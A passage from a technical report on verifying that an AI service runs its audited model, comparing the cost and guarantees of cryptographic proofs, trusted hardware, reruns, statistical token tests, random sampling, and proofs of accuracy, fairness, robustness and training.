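FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens the model processes, but a default proof checks only one output token per request. A batch of 24 requests therefore produces 24 checked tokens in 223 seconds. An optional setting covers whole replies, but it is looser because it does not require each token to be the model's first choice.

Suppose the clinic sends a record of 524 tokens and gets a reply of 500, which together just fit FlashProve's limit. Solberg gives a public price of $2.50 an hour for the RTX PRO 6000. The estimates below use the same price for the H100, which may cost more. They also assume that the optional setting takes as long as the default, and that each default proof costs as much as one for a full 1,024 tokens.

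| Proof | GPU time | Price | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, one token | 9.3 seconds | 0.65 cents | 19 MB |
| FlashProve, a separate proof for each of the 500 tokens | 77 minutes | $3.23 | 9.4 GB |
| FlashProve, all tokens with the looser test | 9.3 seconds | 0.65 cents | 19 MB |
| Sable, the whole reply exactly | At most 92.5 seconds | At most 6.4 cents | At most 135 MiB |

Sable's row is for a smaller model with public weights. Its price covers up to 4,096 tokens, so the clinic could send much longer records. For a company with secret weights, the realistic choice today is FlashProve's looser test. At 1,000 replies a day, it would cost about $6.50 a day and require the clinic to download 19 GB. Checking the proofs 24 at a time would take about 15 minutes, if running the checks in parallel doesn't slow them down. The expense, download and checking time are small for medical advice.

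These requirements are much larger for a popular chatbot. A service with a billion requests of this size a day would need more than 100,000 H100s working constantly on proofs, and would send out 19 petabytes of proofs a day. According to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, which is more than 16 million requests at 24 per batch. A billion requests a day would exhaust a commitment in 24 minutes, but making a new one takes 39 minutes, so the company would have to prepare several in parallel and show that each one stands for the weights the auditor tested. If a company proved requests one at a time, a commitment would cover only 688,127 of them.

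### How to read an overhead figure

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is vLLM running the same model on eight H100s. Song describes this baseline as prefill, in which a model reads a whole text at once. Writing a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead should be lower relative to the total GPU time for a written reply.

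In Solberg's results, the ratio of proving time to running time depends heavily on which software runs the model. Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own integer software, but about 90 times as long as running it on SGLang with 8-bit floating-point numbers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 4,096-token text, the ratio against Solberg's software is only 17, mainly because that software generates about five tokens a second with this model. A buyer should therefore ask for the proving time in seconds and the hardware used, as well as the ratio.

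An overhead of 72 to 94 also means that proving one reply in every hundred would nearly double the company's bill for GPU time.

### Paying in accuracy

The company also has to run a model the prover can handle, which may be slightly worse than the original. Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original and with two common 8-bit versions. "Agreement" here means how often a version's most probable next token matches the original's.

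| Version | Increase in perplexity | Agreement | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, bfloat16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers in matrix products | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The loss on the two tests is modest, but neither test measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. Solberg traced about a third of the increase in perplexity to using 8-bit numbers for the queries and keys in attention. Using 12 bits would help, but some scores would then reach about a billion (2^30), and Sable's table of exponentials has only about 8 million entries (2^23). So a provable version would need an extra rounding step for every attention score.

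FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At these rates, 500-token replies from the two models would almost certainly differ somewhere. Solberg adds that FlashProve's developers did not test how well the integer model performs tasks, so a customer can't tell from the published figures whether the different tokens make the replies worse.

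Running the exact integer model can also be slower. Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds to process 4,096 input tokens and generate 16, while the 8-bit version on SGLang took about 1.1 seconds.

Song proposes proving only random pieces of the ordinary floating-point computation, which would avoid the loss of accuracy and, in principle, most of the proving work. So far the prototype is slow: it took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 600 million parameters, even with settings that require about half as many samples as Song's default.

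### Prospects for the largest models

In August 2026, noze advised anyone deciding at that time to use trusted hardware if they could accept its limits, because cryptographic proofs had so little published evidence behind them. It could calculate the overhead only for Cao and colleagues' small network. By November, FlashProve and Sable had public code and measurements for models hundreds or thousands of times larger than GPT-2. At the workshop in May, Bing-Jyue Chen of the Kang lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had already described how proofs had been catching up with inference over two years. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

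FlashProve's overhead would fall from 72 to about 1.3 if proving became another 54 times cheaper while the cost of inference stayed the same. This is too optimistic as a forecast, because some of the past gain came from better GPUs, which also speed up ordinary inference. Replies could still be slow even with low overhead, because each customer has to wait for their own proof. Buying more GPUs lets a company prove more requests, but it shortens that wait only if the prover can divide a single request among many machines.

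*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates technologies for governing AI services by readiness. "Near-term" technologies exist but need two to three years of integration or scaling up. "Requires R&D" means that key components are missing and may take five to ten years. FlashProve seems close to "near-term" for short requests to a model of Maverick's size, while proving long private conversations with the largest models is closer to "requires R&D".

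Memory is one reason. FlashProve keeps about 232 GB of weights in ordinary memory, while some frontier models have weights that take up several terabytes, according to the workshop report. Customers also expect to use long texts, which make the witness larger. Gemma 4 31B accepts up to 256,000 tokens, but Attestable's prover handles only a sixteenth of that.

Adding some missing features will also require more computation. None of the large-model provers with public code has yet been shown to hide the weights, cover random sampling and handle long texts in the same proof. Solberg plans to add zero knowledge to Sable through recursion, which should also make the final proof much smaller. The first recursive layer should take about 10% as much computation as the main proof. Solberg has built the part that handles hashing, but not the part for the rest of the verifier's arithmetic or the layers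 that would hide the weights.

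## Cheaper checks by trusted hardware, re-running and statistics

No prover with public code can yet produce exact proofs of long replies from a secret model, but the clinic can get weaker evidence with much less computation. A processor can sign a report of the program it is running, an auditor can run the model again, or a statistical test can check for signs of a different model. The company can also prove only a random sample of its replies.

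### Signed reports from trusted hardware

Trusted hardware runs a program in encrypted memory, isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. Intel's version for cloud servers is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA has added a similar mode to its GPUs. Attestation lets a distant customer check which program is running inside. The clinic could use it as follows:

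1. The company shows its serving software to the auditor, who reviews it, builds it and publishes its hash. This is the expected measurement.
2. When the company starts the software, the processor hashes everything it loads into the protected memory. The software then loads the weights, and stops if they don't match the commitment C in the auditor's report.
3. The clinic sends a fresh nonce. The software creates a key for the connection and asks the processor for a report.
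4. The processor puts the measurement, its firmware version and a hash of the nonce and the key into the report. It signs the report with a secret key stored in the chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The clinic checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, and the measurement against the auditor's. It also checks the nonce and the firmware version before it sends the patient's record.

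The reply then comes from the tested model with the tested settings, if the reviewed software has no serious bugs. Trusted hardware can also hide the input, as Allen and colleagues note, so the company need not see the patient's record. A cryptographic proof alone doesn't hide the input.

Trusted hardware can run a model in its ordinary number format, with ordinary sampling and long texts. A language model on one H100 usually slows by less than 10%, mostly because data is encrypted on its way to and from the GPU. Large cloud companies already rent out such machines, and Meta uses them for Private Processing in WhatsApp. However, current systems are generally impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

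The clinic has to trust the chip makers to design the hardware correctly and protect their signing keys. It also has to trust anyone with physical access to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that people often confuse evidence about a machine's software with evidence about who has custody of the machine.

Since 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks that broke attestation on some current Intel and AMD processors. One of them, TEE.fail, used a device that costs under $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek. The attack also defeated attestation on NVIDIA's GPUs, because they rely on the processor's protected virtual machines. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on Intel TDX with a small device that an attacker can install in minutes.

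A company that can forge reports could run any model without the clinic noticing. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers could also copy a protected machine's memory and then restore its original state, leaving no sign of tampering.

The makers reply that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. AMD did release updates for a different attack that requires physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an extra layer of defence.

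That position is reasonable for a customer who worries mainly about remote hackers. It helps the clinic less, because the clinic suspects the company, which may own the server. The clinic could require the company to rent its machines from an independent cloud provider. The company would then usually need help from the provider's staff to cheat by a physical attack.

Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that produces valid attestation reports. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden also found that an attacker can show a customer a genuine machine's report while diverting the customer's data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists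 WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems.

Governments checking each other's data centres would face even stronger attackers. For that case, the workshop report suggests adding sensors that measure power consumption from outside. These sensors provide much less detail, but they don't depend on the inspected party's own chips.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the computation and compare the result with the company's reply. With deterministic kernels and a record of the request, the seed and the software versions, an honest rerun gives exactly the same tokens. A single different token then means that the company made an error, cheated or kept a false record.

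A rerun can take less computing time than generating the original reply, because the auditor can run the model over the finished text in one pass. This pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

This works well for public models. For a secret model, the company has to give the auditor a copy of the weights or let the auditor run the check in its data centre, and the clinic has to trust the auditor's verdict.

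A customer without a trusted auditor can pay two companies to run the same public model. If their replies match, the customer accepts. If not, a referee with an ordinary computer can find out which one is wrong:

1. Each company commits to its full list of intermediate results.
2. The referee compares the two results at the midpoint. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first half.
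3. The referee halves the disputed stretch again and again. For a million operations, this takes 20 rounds.
4. The companies now agree on the inputs to one operation but not on its output. The referee carries out that operation and rejects the company that got it wrong.

The method identifies the right reply if at least one company is honest and the arithmetic is exact. If both companies run the same cheaper model, their replies match and no dispute begins.

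Cryptographers proposed this kind of refereed computation for general programs more than a decade ago. opML applied it to large AI models in 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that opML provided no measurements, and adds its own protocol for two servers. Verde, from the company Gensyn, also narrows disputes to a single operation and covers training as well as inference.

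*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second company with a deposit. The operator, the company that runs the model, puts up money that it loses if it cheats. For each request, the operator signs hashes of the input and output and publishes encrypted copies of both texts. Anyone then has a fixed period to challenge the reply. If someone does, a committee of verifiers reruns the whole request, without first narrowing the dispute, and votes on whether its result matches the operator's byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee confirm the reply, the operator loses its deposit.

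One honest verifier can detect a false reply by rerunning the request, but punishing the operator requires an honest committee. EigenAI assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the money at stake. The verifiers also decrypt the request inside trusted hardware, so an attack on that hardware could expose patients' records.

Without a dispute, the service costs little more than ordinary inference. But a false reply stands if nobody challenges it in time. Customers can reduce this risk by asking a few randomly chosen verifiers for a cheaper "light audit". This audit carries no penalty by itself but can lead to a formal challenge.

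### Comparing tokens with a trusted copy

Exact comparison fails when the company and the auditor use different GPUs or software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose a test called Token-DiFR that allows for small numerical differences:

1. The company generates a reply using a random seed that the auditor also knows.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the reply, and gets a score for every possible token at each position.
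3. The auditor adds the noise that the seed produces. The token with the highest total is the one the trusted copy would have picked.
4. At each position, the auditor subtracts the total of the company's token from the highest total. The gap is zero if the tokens match.
5. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages of honest machines.

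Suppose the highest total at one position is 21.30. If the company's token has 21.28, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02. A token with 17.90 would leave a gap of 3.40, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens in each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. A slightly altered model often picks the same token more than 95% of the time, so the test needs many tokens to detect the alteration.

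| Change to the model or its settings | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | About 1,000–5,000 |
| Sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on matching hardware |

The last change was hard to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest machines included different types of GPU, because their normal variation hid it. The test also had trouble detecting a simulated bug that made the software choose at random between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large gaps solved both problems.

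Mistakes like these do happen. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most probable tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. They also cite tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' tool use matched the reference only 61% to 72% of the time.

A simpler test averages the probability that the trusted copy assigns to each token. It needs no shared seed, but a company can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until the average looks right. In an experiment that used this adjustment, Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper models.

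Customers of models with public weights can use Token-DiFR today by requesting greedy decoding, which needs no seed. But a company could recognise these requests and use the right model only for them. If the weights are secret, only the company or an auditor who has them can run the test.

The results also allow 1% of honest batches to fail, so an auditor who tests 1,000 honest batches a day will get about ten false alarms. A failed batch is therefore a reason to test more, not proof of cheating. The test is poorly suited to detecting a single altered word, because averaging and the cap on large gaps both reduce the word's effect.

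Activation-DiFR, a related method, has the company send a compressed summary of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But these summaries don't show that the model generated the text, because a company could write any text itself, run the right model over it and send valid summaries.

### Opening random parts of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues describe a method that lets a customer who doesn't have the weights check a reply by inspecting a small part of the computation. The company commits to the weights in advance. After each reply, it also commits to the trace, which contains every intermediate value. The customer then randomly selects one value in the output layer, one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input. For each value on this path, the company reveals all the values that fed into it and the weights applied to them, and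 the customer recalculates the value.

Checking isolated values would be less effective. When a company runs a different model, the errors appear mainly in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the real input.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Company's time for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388 seconds |
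| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Customer's time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

Checking a path takes so much less computation because it gives a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues show that it works if two models with clearly different outputs also differ in many of their intermediate values. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 25 short texts and found such differences on every path they tested. They also tried to forge traces by optimisation, and every one of about 3.5 million path checks exposed the forgery.

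These tests cover only particular attacks. If a company changes a single value in a layer with 4,096 values, one random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it, so detecting the change with 95% probability would take about 12,300 paths. Security against arbitrary changes to generated text remains an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so the method doesn't currently suit secret models.

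In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) use cryptographic proofs for the parts they select. They split a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 chunks. The company commits to the values at every boundary before it learns which chunks it has to prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the proof to the prompt and the answer, and in their test it also proved three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a large server without GPUs.

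If one of the other 161 chunks is false, the chance of selecting it with three random chunks is 3/161, or about 1.9%. A stronger proof for each chunk would not improve this, but selecting 20 random chunks would raise the chance to 12%.

The random choice must also come from outside the company. With Fiat–Shamir, the company could retry in private until the hash selected only honestly computed chunks, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. Lim and Yong recommend that an independent service record the commitments before the customer or a public source of randomness supplies the challenge.

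### Hidden test tokens

Some services hide the prompt from the company by using secure multi-party computation, in which several servers compute on pieces of the input that reveal nothing on their own. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use the same secrecy to check the model.

A trusted party first calculates the correct scores for many sets of test tokens. The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and adjusts the attention step so that the test tokens and the real prompt don't affect each other. The customer then compares the scores the company returns with the stored ones. Because the company can't tell which tokens are tests, it has to run the right model on every token to be sure of passing.

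Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9. A single training step on one example changed them by at least 471, and reducing the weights to 8-bit precision changed them by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest setting the rejection threshold for the total difference between 15 and 20.

For a 100-token prompt, the chance of guessing all three test positions is about one in 177,000. But a company that leaves out one token at random still passes 97% of the time, even though the reply may be wrong. This saves it almost nothing, so the weakness matters more if the company wants to sabotage replies than to cut costs.

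The test tokens add very little computation, but private inference adds a lot. For a single forward pass, one version of the method was about 15 times faster than a leading zero-knowledge system but still far slower than ordinary inference. The method therefore makes most sense for customers who already use private inference.

### Checking a random share of the replies

The clinic can reduce the cost of any check by using it on only some replies. If it checks each reply with probability p, and k replies are false, the chance that it checks at least one false reply is

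1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 300, this is 95%. At FlashProve's overhead of about 72 times, proving 1% of replies adds about 72% to the company's GPU time. Rerunning the same share of replies adds much less.

| Share of replies checked | False replies needed for a 95% chance of detection | Extra GPU time with FlashProve | Extra GPU time with reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.2% | At most 0.1% |
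| 1% | 299 | 72% | At most 1% |
| 10% | 29 | 720% | At most 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 7,200% | At most 100% |

After receiving the replies, the clinic has to choose at random which ones to check, because a company that knows the choice in advance can behave well on those replies alone. The company must therefore keep the records it needs to prove any reply later.

The formula also assumes that checking a false reply always detects it. If a check detects a false reply only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k false replies becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^k. With Lim and Yong's d = 1.9% and p = 1%, it would take about 16,000 false replies to reach 95%. The checks must also be independent. Lim and Yong can prove 12 requests together to save time, but these share one random choice of chunks, so they don't count as 12 independent checks.

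Random checks work well against a company that cheats regularly. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 replies a day and checks 1% of them. If the company uses a cheaper model for every reply, the clinic will almost certainly notice within a day. If it does so for only ten a day, the clinic has a 95% chance of noticing within a month.

Penalties can deter cheating even when detection is unlikely. If a false reply earns the company g and the clinic detects it with probability d, cheating loses money on average when the penalty exceeds g(1 − d)/d. With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. If a cheaper model saves one cent per reply, a penalty of one dollar is enough. But if someone offers $100,000 for one altered reply, the penalty must exceed $9.9 million.

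The evidence also has to be strong enough to justify the penalty. If an exact rerun finds a mismatch, the rerun can be repeated in front of a court or an arbitrator, but a failed statistical test is weak evidence on its own if the test wrongly flags 1% of honest batches.

Random checks offer little protection when a single reply matters. If an attacker changes one patient's advice, checking a random 1% of replies misses the change 99 times out of 100, and a later penalty doesn't undo the harm. The clinic should check every reply that could cause serious harm before anyone acts on it, and check a random share of the rest.

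The table compares the methods as the clinic might use them. The cost is in addition to running the model once.

| Method | What must be true | What a pass shows | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip makers are trustworthy, nobody has broken the hardware, and the software is sound | The reviewed software and the stated model produced the reply | Usually below 10% |
| Exact rerun | The auditor is honest and has the weights, and the arithmetic is repeatable | The reply is exactly what the model computes | At most one more run |
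| Two companies and a referee | At least one company is honest, and the arithmetic is repeatable | The same as an exact rerun | One more run, plus about 20 rounds in a dispute |
| EigenAI | Someone challenges false replies in time, and honest verifiers hold two-thirds of the stake | Nobody has successfully challenged the reply | Little without a dispute, several reruns with one |
| Token-DiFR | The auditor has the weights and knows the seed | The batch shows no detectable change to the model or its settings | One reading pass for the auditor |
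| Random path | The company can reveal some weights, and cheats only by using another model | A very different model is unlikely | Milliseconds, and about 3.4 MB per check |
| Hidden test tokens | The prompt stays private, and the stored scores are correct | The right model processed the test tokens | A few tokens, plus the high cost of private inference |
| FlashProve on 1% of replies | The proofs are sound, and the company cannot predict the choice | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 300 replies were false | About 72% more GPU time |

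## Certifying the accuracy, fairness, robustness or training of a hidden model

Trusted hardware, reruns and random sampling all check individual replies. The clinic also relies on the spring audit, which judged the model as a whole. A company can keep its model's weights secret and still prove that the model reaches a certain score, treats two groups alike, withstands small changes to an input, or came from a certain training run.

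### Proving a score without showing the model

To prove the model's accuracy, the company and the auditor can do the following:

1. The company commits to its weights.
2. The auditor sends test cases with the correct answers.
3. The company runs the model on every case and proves that each output came from the committed weights.
4. It then proves that all those proofs are valid, that they refer to the same commitment, and that the outputs match the correct answers in, say, 9,120 of 9,500 cases.
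5. The auditor receives this last proof and the score, 96%. The individual outputs stay in the witness.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) was an early demonstration of proved test results, using small models such as handwritten-digit classifiers. Its simplest version skips step 4 and publishes every output with its proof. This took less than 100 MB for the digits.

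Publishing the outputs could let a competitor train a copy of the model. But if the company reveals only the score, outsiders can't use the results to check anything else. For example, a face-recognition system can have high overall accuracy and still do much worse on women and people with darker skin. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which scores to ask for.

One common fairness score is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a model approves 62% of men's applications and 55% of women's, the gap is 7 percentage points. The company can prove this gap the same way it proves accuracy. But the gap doesn't depend on whether the decisions are right, so a model that approves the best-qualified men and a random selection of women could have a gap of zero.

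*FairZK* (2025) speeds up fairness proofs by avoiding a separate proof for each test case. It proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, point out that this approach relies on aggregated statistics and gives weaker bounds than checking individual decisions.

### Tests that the company has already seen

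The order of the first two steps is essential. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest company can get a bad model certified if it sees the audit data before it commits. Some of their certified models were over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on fresh cases from the same source. Others had a fairness gap close to 0 in the audit and close to 1, the largest possible, on fresh data.

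All the proofs were valid, because they concerned only the audit data. The problem is much more severe than ordinary overfitting, in which a model does somewhat worse on new cases because it has partly memorised old ones. The company could choose how the model behaved on the audit data almost independently of how it behaved on other data.

Proving that the company followed the stated training procedure doesn't prevent this, because the company can follow it honestly and still get such a model. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation either. In some experiments, the company needed to know only a small part of the audit data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which classify cases by a series of simple questions, but preliminary results suggest that neural networks have the same problem.

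Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable as described, and three more would be vulnerable with public test data, which their papers suggest using. The other three resisted the attack, including two that keep checking fairness while customers use the model. Model providers often know the test data, because auditors use public benchmarks or send providers their data before making sure the model is final.

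### Committing first and testing on fresh data

The auditor can fix this by drawing the test cases after the company has committed to its weights. The cases must be independent of the model and its training data. The company then can't adapt the model to the test, and the score is some evidence of how the model performs on other cases from the same source.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of cases the auditor needs. For n independent cases, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most

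2e^(−2nδ²).

For a margin of two percentage points (δ = 0.02) and a 0.1% chance of error, n must be at least ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 9,500.

| Margin | Cases for a 0.1% chance of error | Cases for a 2^-100 chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,500 | about 14,000 |
| 2 points | about 9,500 | about 87,500 |
| 1 point | about 38,000 | about 350,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.8 million | about 35 million |

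With 9,500 cases, the statistical error of one in 1,000 is about 10^27 times the soundness error of 2^-100, so a stronger proof would not noticeably increase the auditor's confidence. Nine times as many cases would make the two errors equal but leave the margin at two points. Halving the margin at the same statistical error takes four times as many cases.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the company claims an error rate of at most 5%. A model that meets this claim could still do slightly worse on the sample, so the auditor might accept a measured error rate of up to 7%. A model that passes could then have a true error rate of up to 9%.

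Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy, so its bound is looser than necessary when errors are rare. If the model made no errors in 9,500 cases, the auditor could conclude with 99.9% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.07%. The rule of three uses the same calculation at 95% confidence.

Measuring fairness can require much larger samples. If a minority makes up 5% of patients, 9,500 random cases include only about 475 from that group, and the margin of error for its approval rate is about nine points. The auditor can reduce that margin to two points by drawing 9,500 cases from each group, but the margin for the difference between the groups' approval rates would still be up to four points.

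The proofs themselves are affordable for a simple test. If every question is multiple choice with a single-token answer, 9,500 FlashProve proofs would take about 25 hours of GPU time, cost about $60, and occupy 178 GB. They would reveal each answer, because FlashProve doesn't include a proof of the total score.

The company has to see the test cases to run the model on them, so the auditor can't safely use them again for the next model. A clinic that wants to audit every update would need thousands of new patient records each time, and permission to show them to the company. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts. If a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing one audit, a company that submits 100 bad models has up to a 10% chance of getting one through.

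### Robustness around one input

A test score is an average, but the clinic may want to know whether a small error in one patient's record could change the result. A robustness certificate answers this for every input within a given distance ε of the original input x₀. Zhong and colleagues use a common definition of distance, under which each number in the input can change by at most ε:

*For every x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, then the model gives x and x₀ the same class.*

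There are usually too many such inputs to test, so the company calculates with ranges instead. This is called interval analysis. Take a tiny model that predicts a patient's risk from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, using two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The score is h₁ − h₂, and the model predicts "high risk" if it is positive. For a patient with measurements of 3 and 1, the neurons give 4 and 2, so the score is 2. If each measurement could be off by 0.4, the analysis goes as follows:

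1. x₁ is between 2.6 and 3.4, and x₂ is between 0.6 and 1.4.
2. h₁ is therefore between 3.2 and 4.8, and h₂ is between 1.2 and 2.8.
3. The score is at least 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4 and at most 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6.

The score is always positive, so the prediction is the same for all these measurements. If the measurements could be off by 0.6, the same method would give a lowest score of 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4, so it couldn't certify the prediction. The prediction would still be robust, because the real minimum is 0.8. The method gives a lower number because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 2.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 3.6, and x₁ can't be both at once.

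The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that approximate methods can prove a property, but when they fail, the property may still hold. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take impractically long on large networks.

A method called CROWN reduces the error by keeping each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs. In the example, both sums are positive throughout the region, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.4, the score is at least 0.8, so CROWN can certify the prediction.

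If a neuron's input z can be either negative or positive, CROWN encloses max(0, z) between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 3, for example, the lower line is z and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). The gap between the lines introduces some error, which can grow from layer to layer.

Zhong and colleagues built PANDA to prove CROWN's results for hidden weights. The company runs CROWN as usual and then proves that the bounds are valid, which takes less work than proving how it found them. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, the company must prove that a line stays above the curve over a whole range. It needs to check at most four points: the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. These are enough because the gap between the line and the curve is always smallest at one of them.

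Knowing which points lie inside the range could reveal something about the weights, so PANDA uses conditions that have the same form in every case.

### Rounding errors in certificates

Translating these methods into whole numbers can make a certificate false. Suppose the lowest possible score is −0.001. At a scale of 256, this becomes −0.256, which rounds to 0. The prover could then give a valid proof that the rounded score never falls below zero, even though the model's actual score does.

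*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identified this gap in earlier zero-knowledge certificates. Rounding also affects ordinary certification software, but the fixed-point numbers in proof systems lose more precision. Azkaban uses interval operations that remain sound despite rounding, including new methods for division and sums of products. In general, these operations round lower limits down and upper limits up. In the example, −0.256 becomes −1, so the prover can't issue the false certificate. Because this rounding widens the ranges, some true properties also get no certificate.

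Azkaban supports ordinary and convolutional networks. Das and colleagues report proofs up to two orders of magnitude faster than those of the previous leading system for individual fairness, and for much larger models. Individual fairness requires that changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, does not change the decision, which makes it closely related to robustness.

| | FairProof, an earlier fairness system | PANDA |
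|---|---|---|
| Largest model | About 100 parameters | 2.9 million parameters |
| Proving time for that model | 66 seconds | 226 to 334 seconds |
| Checking time | 0.02 seconds | 10 to 14 seconds |
| Proof size | 19 KB | 17 to 32 MB |

PANDA is faster than Azkaban and has smaller proofs, according to Zhong and colleagues, but it doesn't rule out false certificates caused by rounding. In their tests, PANDA certified every input that CROWN certified. They didn't run it on inputs that CROWN rejected, so the tests couldn't show whether PANDA certifies some of those by mistake. The software they timed also left out the zero-knowledge part, which they expect to increase the proving time by only a small constant factor.

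Many inputs get no certificate. CROWN certified 54 of 100 test cases for a model that sorts medical queries into high and low risk, but only 3 for a model that detects whether a text came from a person or a robot. The remaining cases might be fragile, or the method might not be precise enough to certify them.

The largest model in PANDA's tests is more than 100,000 times smaller than the one FlashProve can handle. CROWN's computation grows with the cube of a network's width and the square of its number of layers. By that rule, a network with 32 layers of width 4,096 would take PANDA about 11 days per input on the single processor core used in its tests. Certifying a language model would also require bounds for attention and a useful definition of a small change to a text. Distance between numerical inputs is easy to define, but a small edit to a text, such as adding the word "not", should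 often change the answer.

A robustness certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. A model that predicts "low risk" for everyone is perfectly robust.

### Proving how a company trained a model

In principle, a company can prove that it carried out every step of its training run correctly. For each step, it proves that it took the examples from the committed data, calculated the adjustments correctly and applied them to the weights. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the proofs form a chain from the random starting weights to the final model.

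A training step takes more arithmetic than running the model because it includes a backward pass to calculate the weight adjustments. The table gives published proving times, mostly as collected in *zkLLMPoT*. Kaizen and ZKAudit prove steps of full training, while VeriLoRA proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which takes less computation and adjusts only a small set of added weights. Confidential-DPproof proves training with a privacy guarantee. zkLLMPoT proves only the result of a test on the finished model.

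| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million | One training step | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | About 250 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Simple classifier, 41,000 | A complete training run | 100 hours |
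| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days, for a model tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

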